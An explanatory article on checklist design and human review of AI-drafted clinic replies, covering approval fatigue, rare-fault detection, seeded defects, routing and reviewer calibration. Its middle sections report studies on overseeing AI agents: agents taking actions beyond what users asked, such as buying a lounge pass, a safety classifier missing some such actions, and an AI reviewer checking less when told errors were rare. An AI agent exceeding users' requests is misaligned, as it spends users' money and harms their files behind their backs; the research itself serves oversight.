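|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Developers were far better at finding flaws when told what to look for, but neither checklist brought a detectable further improvement. This is surprising because the checklists pointed to the flaws, and the review tool warned developers who left questions unanswered. Many developers still missed the flaw even when their checklist included a relevant question.

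The shorter list may have been somewhat better for the second flaw. With so few developers, the gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance, but the true gap could also be that large or larger. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end. If the long list drove some of them away, those who stayed were unusually patient. Nurses who review drafts all day can't leave, and may rush instead.

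Developers who spent longer on the review were also more likely to find the logged password, even after the researchers accounted for experience and instructions. The developers chose their own pace, though, so the longer reviews may have come from more careful people.

Telling reviewers how to work through a list can also make their reviews worse. An experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues gave some reviewers a simple checklist and others a guided one with directions on where to look and when. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that the simple list gave better results on complex changes, because the guided one restricted how people explored the code. The participants had little experience of code review, so the result may not hold for experts.

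### Checklists for medical diagnosis

Cockpit checklists mostly guard against slips, which are lapses in a routine the person knows well. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes slips from mistakes, which often come from a lack of experience or training. According to AHRQ's *Checklists*, lists of infection-control steps greatly reduced bloodstream infections in intensive care, but checklists may suit diagnosis poorly because it depends more on problem-solving.

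Reviewing a draft involves both slips and mistakes. If a nurse forgets to look for the ibuprofen warning, that is a slip, and a question on the checklist will probably help. The question won't help a nurse who reads "naproxen" and doesn't know what it is, because that mistake comes from missing knowledge.

Checklists have not consistently improved diagnosis. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed research up to February 2022 in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* and found 14 tests of whether checklists improved diagnosis. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Four of the five studies that compared people before and after they used a checklist found an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. The trials deserve more weight because before-and-after studies give people a second look at the case, which may help even without a checklist.

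The content of the questions seems to matter at least as much as their number. AHRQ summarises an experiment in which medical students made better diagnoses with a list of possible diseases, but not with a general list of reminders to avoid biased thinking. Another experiment, on reading electrocardiograms, found no difference between a specific list, a general list and no list.

Lavender and Greer (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, had 32 radiologists search chest scans for small growths in the lungs. The last scan also showed a breast tumour more than 9 cm across. After each scan, 18 of the radiologists answered a very short checklist with questions such as "Did you remember to check your blind spots?" Almost 80% of both groups failed to report the tumour. The study had only a quarter of the participants it needed to detect a moderate effect, but this checklist is clearly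 not a solution if so many people who use it still miss a tumour that size.

Lavender and Greer describe an earlier study by Williams and colleagues that used the same scan. When radiologists were searching for lung growths, 66% did not report the tumour. When a different group had to mark which of six named abnormalities were present, only 1 of 30 missed it. The study did not randomly assign radiologists to the two tasks, but the difference is large. Six specific questions take longer to answer than three vague ones, but they appear to be far more useful.

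Even specific lists can hinder experts. Radiologists who find one abnormality tend to miss others, which is called satisfaction of search (SOS). A nurse who spots a misspelt name and then overlooks the naproxen would make the same error. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 observers read 57 chest X-rays with a checklist, once with an added artificial growth and once without. The added growth did not make them miss more of the real abnormalities. But their accuracy was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for observers in an earlier study who described their search aloud on the same X-rays. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

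Those observers had to look away from the image to use the list, which may have disrupted their search. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016) avoided that problem by using a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists, but the checklist still didn't help. Adding an artificial growth to an image made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, as it had in a recent study of the same effect.

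Beginners may benefit more from a checklist. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) gave 40 medical students an hour to read 18 chest X-rays, and gave a random half of them a checklist. The checklist had dozens of pitfalls and commonly missed findings, grouped under seven areas of the body. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, while students without it found 41.9%. The checklist made no clear difference on X-rays with one abnormality or none, but there were only five of those.

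Kok and colleagues suggest that students gain from a list because they have no automatic mental checklist. If so, the clinic's list will help a new nurse more than an experienced pharmacist, who may do better to read the draft before going through the questions. Four of the students wanted a more concise list and four wanted a more extensive one.

### The five-to-nine rule

A popular rule of thumb limits checklists to between five and nine items. It is best known from Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), which links the numbers to the limits of working memory, or how much a person can keep in mind at once. In the same passage, the Boeing checklist designer Daniel Boorman treats the rule as flexible, because a crew may have 20 seconds in one situation and several minutes in another.

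Working memory is a weak reason for the rule, because people write checklists so that they don't have to remember the items. The US aviation regulation that Degani and Wiener quote requires cockpit procedures to spare crews from relying on memory in the same way. The limit on working memory would matter for a nurse who memorises the questions and then reads the draft once, looking for everything together, but it matters little for one who answers one question at a time with the list on the screen.

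The experiments don't support a particular number of items either. Braz and colleagues found no clear difference between a 7-question checklist and a 22-question one, which they had designed to follow different published advice to keep a checklist to one page. A list of dozens of findings helped the medical students, but a very short list didn't help the radiologists. In the illustration above, the best length depended on how much time the nurse had.

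Boorman's point about time is more useful than the rule. The clinic can time a few nurses as they answer each question properly, then compare the total with the time they have. If six questions take three minutes and the nurses have only two minutes, the list is too long, even though it satisfies the rule.

### Ways to shorten a list

According to *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide to reviewing software, people commonly keep adding items to a checklist without removing old ones until it is too long to use. Suppose the clinic has added eight questions to its original six after a year of complaints. None of the eight needs to stay on the list for every draft.

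| Added question | What the clinic does with it |
|---|---|
| Does the name match the patient's record? | A program checks it |
| Is the reply under 250 words? | A program checks it |
| Do the links work? | A program checks it |
| Is the dose right for a child? | Appears only if the patient is a child |
| Is the advice safe in pregnancy? | Appears only if the patient is or may be pregnant |
| Is the advice safe with kidney disease? | Appears only if the record lists it |
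| Is the tone friendly? | A nurse checks a sample of replies each month |
| Did you check the draft carefully? | The clinic deletes it |

The last question resembles the one about blind spots, and a nurse in a hurry will answer yes to it. The question about tone can be limited to a sample of drafts because an unfriendly reply does little harm. Checking only some sentences in each draft would also save time, but the nurse could miss a dangerous one.

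Merging questions makes the list look shorter without saving any work. Berman and Dismukes describe a cockpit checklist item, "hydraulics", that required pilots to check both the pump switches and the pressure gauges. Some pilots looked only at the switches before answering for both. If the clinic merged criteria 2 and 3 into "Does the draft give the reason and offer paracetamol?", nurses might easily answer after checking only one of the two.

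Automation is the cleanest way to shorten a list, provided that a machine can really make the check. Boeing's normal checklists for the 757 omitted items that the aircraft's computers monitored. Some airlines kept these items on their lists anyway because automatic systems can fail. On Flight 1141 and on a Northwest Airlines flight that crashed in Detroit, the systems that should have warned the crew about the flaps failed. The clinic should therefore give its program a few faulty drafts every day to confirm that it catches them. If the program stops working, its questions should go back on the nurse's list.

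Showing only the questions that apply saves reading time. In the illustration, suppose that only 8 of the 20 questions apply to a draft. Reading all 20 takes the nurse 80 of the 120 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds to check the draft against each question that applies. The nurse catches 22% of the faults that this draft could have. If only the 8 questions appear, the nurse has 11 seconds for each check and catches 42%.

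Rousey and Sharma proposed a list that would adapt to the answers to a few opening questions about the website, but their slides report no test of it. Braz and colleagues tested an ideal version, a seven-question list made by researchers who knew which questions applied, and even that produced no clear gain. Shortening a list this way also depends on accurate records. If a patient's record omits kidney disease, the question about it won't appear, and the nurse will have no sign that anything is missing. Questions about the most serious faults should therefore always appear.

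Those questions should also come first. Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items at the start, where an interruption is less likely to cut them off, even if this breaks the natural order of the list. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on code review, partially supports this. In it, 106 developers reviewed five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. Half of the developers saw those two files in swapped positions. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. The position of the other defect made no difference.

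In the clinic's list, criterion 5 is a blocker but comes after three questions that are not, so it should move up to second place. The general question about harm can stay at the end. Once these changes are made, the order should stay the same from draft to draft. Kok and colleagues cite research suggesting that searching in a fixed order matters more than which order is chosen.

Two reviewers can also divide the list. In the illustration, if two nurses have 120 seconds each and both go through all 20 questions, together they catch 18% of the faults, assuming that their errors are independent. If each takes a different ten questions, they catch 33%. But then only one person looks for each kind of fault, so both nurses should answer the questions about the most serious faults. The illustration also leaves out the time both need to read the draft. It makes the most sense to divide the list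 by skill, with the nurse taking criteria 1 to 4 and the pharmacist taking the statements about medicines and doses.

The remaining remedy is to have reviewers record what they see. This makes each answer take longer, so the clinic should save it for the questions that matter most. Degani and Wiener advise pilots to state the value they see on an instrument instead of saying "checked". One pilot who reported a safety problem argued that stating the value takes no more time than saying "checked" and is much harder to do without looking. Criterion 1 already does this by having the nurse copy the sentence that contains the advice.

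The method doesn't work for a question such as "Is there anything else that could harm the patient?", because a safe draft has no sentence to copy. For criterion 5, the nurse can mark each statement about a medicine and record the entry in the clinic's reference that confirms it. If a draft contains four such statements and the record lists three, the pharmacist can see at once which one the nurse skipped.

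## How attention falls over many reviews in a row

The clinic's nurse reviews many drafts in a row, and most are fine. On the first ten, the nurse reads every line and copies out the sentence about ibuprofen. By the hundredth, "accept" has been right so often that the nurse may give it before finishing the draft. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

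### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in which an AI agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. They then gave the same commands to the classifier that decides in place of the user in the company's "auto mode".

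| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Adding the testers' verdicts to the classifier's would have stopped only six more.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't track anyone's attention over time. If hastier testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the fall.

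Fatigue can't explain most of the failures in this study, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

The setting may have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about how they handled permission prompts, and many may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which it was about to turn on by default.

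The classifier does worse on harder cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

There are signs of a similar decline in everyday work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in those projects fell over roughly the same months.

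Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the AI would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But the code may also have improved, which weakens their argument. The AI tools received updates during those months, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule this out.

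### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These figures measure how often people reject something, not how often they catch a fault, and most of the commands were probably safe. The difference therefore doesn't establish that people review large decisions more carefully than small ones.

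A plan also gives people more to object to. If a person objects to 3% of individual steps and the objections are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. People could therefore produce both figures while paying the same attention to each step.

Another possibility is that plans are easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt whether to approve it. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

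Some indirect evidence suggests that clear descriptions help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in everyday words, including the amount or the recipient. People who decided on all 18 actions refused about 60% of the seven that overreached, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the studies differed in their participants, tasks and share of bad actions.

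To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step, in the same words, into both a plan and a single prompt. Even before anyone runs that experiment, the clinic can show nurses the patient's message, the medication list and the draft on one screen, so that an inattentive nurse at least has the relevant facts in view.

### Rare faults in visual search

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They have studied it for two decades by having people search pictures for objects that are seldom present. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) used displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

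Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools, while people with it missed 10%. Many had noticed the tool, but too late to stop themselves from pressing "absent".

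Hasty key presses probably don't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked at the rare target, or looked at it and dismissed it. In the paper's own experiment, 60 people searched for a letter and regularly reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, although Dewis and colleagues believe rarity also has some effect of its own.

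*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other objects. In the clinic, a vague sentence about painkillers might worry a nurse who has just rejected three drafts but not one who has just accepted ninety. The size of the effect is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

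Reviewers also seem more likely to miss rare kinds of fault. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A nurse who often rejects drafts for lacking a reason or a contact may still miss the one draft in a thousand that recommends naproxen.

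These experiments used pictures that people judged in seconds, while reading a draft takes minutes. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists also take longer, between 30 and 90 seconds per X-ray scan, and that a 2003 study found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research did find the effect in trained radiologists. Nurses who review text are probably affected too, but nobody knows by how much.

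### How much checking pays as faults become rare

Less checking is sometimes the right response to better drafts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a person should check work that an AI system has drafted. The model assumes that finding a fault takes *κ* minutes on average and that the chance of still missing it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*κ*). A missed fault costs *c* minutes later, and a fault caught in time costs *R* minutes to repair. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. If a share *q* of the drafts is faulty, that happens after

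*V* = *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*₀, checking costs more than it saves.

Suppose finding a fault takes a nurse one minute on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 1,010 minutes. Then *q*₀ is 1 in 1,000.

| Faulty drafts | Best checking time per draft | Faulty drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.6 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
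| 1 in 100 | 2.3 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in the drafts saves the nurse 2.3 minutes, until checking is no longer worth the time. Up to that point, patients receive just as many faulty drafts as before, because the nurse spends less time checking as the drafts improve. The exact pattern depends on how the chance of finding an error is assumed to grow with checking time.

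The calculation also requires the nurse to know how often drafts are faulty. Someone would have to check about 3,000 drafts thoroughly and find no faults to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. A nurse who has accepted a hundred drafts in a row has much weaker evidence, especially if they only glanced at the later ones.

In this model, overconfidence loses more time than it saves. If 1 in 10 drafts is faulty but the nurse believes that 1 in 100 is, the nurse checks for 2.3 minutes instead of 4.6 and lets through ten times as many faults. This saves the nurse about 2.4 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the extra faults add about 9 minutes per draft later.

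Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. The reviewer, a version of Claude, had nine figures to check in each of 40 business briefs, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it let no errors through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made no clear difference. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change.

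Instructions for an AI grader should therefore leave out reassuring claims about the quality of the work, and the same precaution is sensible for human reviewers. A line such as "our assistant is right 99% of the time" doesn't help a nurse judge a draft, and it gives the nurse a reason to read less closely.

### Fewer decisions, written reasons and breaks

The clinic could reduce the number of decisions by having some of them cover many replies. For example, a pharmacist could approve one standard reply about ibuprofen and warfarin, and the nurse would then check only that it suits the patient who asked. The pharmacist would have time to read that reply properly because nobody would have to review its wording again.

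People with fewer decisions to make do not necessarily make them more carefully. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But this group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

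Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The task also took only about two minutes, which is too short to show whether fewer prompts relieve fatigue. The result is still evidence against rules that mostly postpone the decision.

There is no direct evidence that making reviewers write a reason for each approval keeps them attentive. It would slow them down, but Becker and colleagues cite a visual search experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect. Writing a general reason such as "Looks fine" can also become as automatic as clicking, so the clinic should keep asking for a sentence copied from the draft.

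Like Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, another inexpensive measure could let nurses undo a mistake: the clinic could hold each accepted reply for ten minutes so that the nurse can take it back. This would help only with faults the nurse notices just after clicking.

Session limits also lack a direct test. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is a reason to try them, but the study did not test whether a break restores attention. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted people to rest after every 200 displays, and those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers but did not test it. The clinic could begin with short sessions if it can measure whether nurses catch more faults in them.

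### Seeded defects

A seeded defect, a known fault that the clinic plants among the ordinary drafts, provides that measure. An example is a reply that recommends naproxen to a patient on warfarin. Airports in many countries do something similar with software that inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. When a screener correctly detects one, the software immediately displays a message that the image was false.

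Seeding can also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. The students found more Ts, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 extra displays and revealed the right answer after each. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

Seeding helped people find only the kinds of target that were seeded. When people searched for two letters and only one appeared in the extra displays, they got no better at finding the other. Seeding seems to help mainly by making a target feel more common, which directs people's eyes towards it. A clinic that seeds only missing ibuprofen warnings should therefore not expect its nurses to find more wrong doses.

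According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Two readers are a demanding comparison, so inserting known cases might still help a clinic that can afford only one reader.

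Feedback should concentrate on the seeded drafts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback on every item, probably because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. A nurse who sees "Correct, this draft was fine" two hundred times a day would learn the same thing.

Choosing how many drafts to seed is a practical problem. Becker and colleagues added one extra display for every five ordinary ones, which would mean 40 seeded drafts for a nurse who reviews 200 a day. Five a day are enough to measure performance, because they give the clinic 100 results after 20 working days. If the nurse caught 70 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. If the clinic spreads the seeded drafts over the day, it can also compare early and late reviews once it has enough results. The software must prevent seeded drafts from being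 sent to patients, even if the nurse accepts them.

### Sending only risky drafts to people

The clinic could also have a program send only risky drafts to the nurse. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly like this. It allows file reads and edits within the project without further checks, and a classifier examines most other actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

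Routing leaves fewer drafts to review and makes faults more common among them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a program sends the nurse 180 risky drafts, including 18 of the faulty ones. Faulty drafts now make up 10% of what the nurse sees instead of 2%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people without the correction key found 69% of the targets at 2% prevalence and 81% at 10%. At those rates, the nurse would catch about 14 of the 20 faulty drafts by reviewing all 1,000. By reviewing only the risky drafts, the nurse would catch about 15 of the 18 and read 820 fewer drafts.

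The gain depends on how many faulty drafts the program misses. If it missed 17% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did with real actions, the nurse would catch about 13 faults. That might still be worthwhile for routine replies, but three or four of the 20 faulty drafts would reach patients without anyone looking at them.

The only direct comparison comes from a third group in Yan's experiment, which reviewed ten of the 18 actions after a program filtered out eight harmless ones. The remaining ten included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, so people should have refused most of what they saw. They stopped only about 54% of the seven, no more than the group that reviewed everything. As with the standing rules, the session was too short for fatigue to have much effect.

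The clinic should choose which replies go to a nurse by how much harm a fault could do, as well as by the program's estimate of how likely a fault is. Every reply to a patient on warfarin would go to a nurse, while a reply about opening hours could go out after an automatic check. The clinic should still have someone read a random sample of the replies that skip review, since otherwise nobody would notice if the program started to miss faults.

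### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, which may not include a clinic's drafting tool. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override or stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It leaves the content of review instructions almost entirely open. It doesn't limit the number of reviews in a row, set a minimum share of faults to catch or require seeded defects, so an organisation could give its reviewers all these abilities and still have them approve most outputs unread.

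## Keeping different reviewers to the same standard

Two nurses who read the same draft equally closely can still reach different verdicts. The same happens in medical training, where supervisors who watch the same trainee with the same patient often give different ratings, whatever form they use. According to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing trainees, supervisors attend to different aspects of the performance, and their standards come partly from their own training, recent experiences and first impressions. They find it fairly easy to identify outstanding and very weak performances but struggle with those in between.

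### Five causes of disagreement

The clinic should find out why its nurses disagree before choosing a remedy.

| Cause | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse is stricter throughout | More failures than colleagues on nearly every criterion | Practice on drafts close to the boundary |
| One nurse reads a criterion differently | Splits concentrate on that criterion | A ruling on what the criterion means |
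| A nurse's standard changes over time | Different answers when old drafts come round again, mostly in one direction | Regular checks against the same judged drafts |
| Slips | No pattern, and the nurse corrects the answer on a second look | Rechecking, shorter sessions or a clearer form |
| The nurses want different things for patients | The split remains after both have explained their reasons and agreed on the facts | A policy decision, or a record of both views |

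Careless mistakes cause more disagreements between reviewers than one might expect. If two nurses share the same standard but each carelessly gives a wrong answer on 5% of drafts, they will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of them. Discussing the standard further would not remove those disagreements.

People can also disagree with themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. When the biopsy showed atypical cells, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A clinic that never shows a nurse the same draft twice can't tell this kind of inconsistency from a lasting difference between two nurses.

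### Telling strictness from a different reading

Suppose the clinic is comparing AI systems and has three nurses give each of four drafts a score out of 10. Drafts 3 and 4 recommend paracetamol under a brand name, Panadol.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 (brand name) | Draft 4 (brand name) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Nurse B | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Nurse C | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |

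B and C are equally strict on average, but B scores every draft 2 points below A, while C agrees with A on the first two drafts and scores the others 4 points lower. C probably thinks that a draft offers paracetamol only if it uses that word.

Adding 2 points to all of B's scores would make them match A's. The same correction would turn C's scores into 10, 8, 7 and 5, which differ from A's on all four drafts instead of two. C needs a ruling on brand names, which would not help B. If the nurses were accepting or rejecting drafts instead of scoring them, there would be no score to correct, so B would have to practise on borderline cases.

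The table doesn't show that A is right. A patient who doesn't know that Panadol is paracetamol might take both and exceed the safe dose, so the pharmacist might well agree with C.

Four drafts can serve as an illustration, but they are too few to judge a colleague by. With yes-or-no answers on a few hundred drafts, the clinic can compare how often each nurse fails drafts on each criterion. It has to assign the drafts at random, or a nurse who handles the most complicated patients will look strict.

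### Calibration step by step

Reviewer calibration means training reviewers on a shared set of already judged examples until they apply the standard the same way. The clinic could start by having two pharmacists separately judge about 40 drafts, about half passes and half failures, with many borderline cases. Where the pharmacists disagree, they should agree on an answer and write down the reason before using the draft in training.

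Each nurse then judges the drafts alone, criterion by criterion. If they discussed the drafts first, the quieter nurses might adopt the first speaker's answer, and the clinic would never learn what they thought.

Next, the group discusses only the cases where the nurses disagreed. Each nurse points to the sentence they based their answer on, and the pharmacist explains the agreed verdict. A vote would settle the verdict without giving anyone a reason they could apply to the next draft. If a disagreement exposes a gap in the instructions, someone also has to revise them.

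The qualifying test should use drafts that the nurses haven't seen. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, had pairs of researchers score 50 chatbot replies, discuss their differences for up to 30 minutes, and score the same replies again in a new order. Each pair repeated this until its average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to new replies. Agreement fell on the new replies for both pairs that followed this procedure, because some of their earlier agreement had come from settling particular cases. They did need fewer repeats to reach 0.7 again.

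A short test also lets weak reviewers through. If the pass mark is 90% on a test of 20 drafts, a nurse who is right 95% of the time passes in 92% of attempts, but a nurse who is right 80% of the time passes in 21%. With 50 drafts, these figures become 96% and 5%. Estimating kappa precisely takes even more drafts. Lee and colleagues estimated from a pilot that its margin of error was about 0.1 with 50 items and 0.05 with 400.

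Passing a trial task once doesn't guarantee that reviewers will apply the same standard afterwards. Lee and colleagues later recruited crowdworkers, who had to reach an average kappa of 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. On the main task, workers with the same guidelines agreed with one another at kappas between 0.09 and 0.58, depending on the guidelines and the quality they were rating. Some of the workers may have qualified by luck. The clinic should therefore slip a few borderline drafts that have already been judged into each nurse's ordinary work every month, alongside any seeded defects. It should repeat some of these drafts to detect changes in the nurse's standard and use new ones for the rest, so that nobody can rely on memory.

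### Evidence from rater training

Personnel researchers have studied calibration for decades under the name frame-of-reference training. The trainer defines each quality raters will judge, such as leadership, and describes what good and poor performance look like. The raters then score a practice example, and the trainer explains which score it deserves and why.

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training, including frame-of-reference training and warnings about common rating errors. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The largest gains seem to have been in how closely raters' scores followed the experts' scores from one person to the next and in how accurately raters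 registered what people had done.

The 1994 analysis also found benefits from observation training, which teaches raters to notice and record behaviour. The clinic's nurses do something similar when they copy out the sentence about ibuprofen. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* gives the effects of observation training as 0.77 standard deviations for rating accuracy and 0.49 for observation accuracy, and adds that researchers have studied this training little. An effect of 0.77 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 78% of untrained raters, if accuracy is normally distributed.

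The trials with health professionals are smaller and less consistent. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists who had never examined students to either two 90-minute online training sessions or studying the scoring rubric on their own. The trained group's scores were closer to the correct ones, both right after training and at a later follow-up. This suggests that emailing instructions to a clinic's nurses may not be enough without training.

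In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar found no significant benefit from rater training among 47 surgeons who assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes another trial, in which 44 surgeons received either a long or a short version of the training. Accuracy was 88% with the long version and 80% with the short one, but the trial may have been too small to establish a difference.

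*Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of teaching by resident doctors, reports a far bigger change, with reliability between raters rising from 0.04 to 0.64 after rater training, where 1 is perfect. But the study compared the raters with their own earlier scores, so practice alone may explain part of the rise.

Calibration may help most when reviewers are new and have no standard of their own. This was true of the physical therapists, while surgeons have been judging knots for years. But these few studies differ in too many other ways to show whether experience explains the results. They also mostly measure accuracy by comparing reviewers' scores with experts' scores, so training that brings the two closer will also teach reviewers the experts' mistakes.

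### How far experts agree on AI output

Qualified people can disagree even when they use the same criteria. In a test of graders for HealthBench, a large medical benchmark, 186 physicians judged whether an AI system's answer met a stated criterion, yes or no. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and found that the physicians were not unanimous on 22.5% of the pairs.

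About 94% of the pairs had exactly two physicians, so agreement was about 77.5%. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering "met" at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of the pairs, so kappa is about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range from HealthBench's report of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. This range must come from a different calculation, because physicians split on between 19% and 30% of the cases in each of the seven groups. The quoted range is close to the physicians' range on macro F1 (0.57 to 0.73), a measure that gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met".

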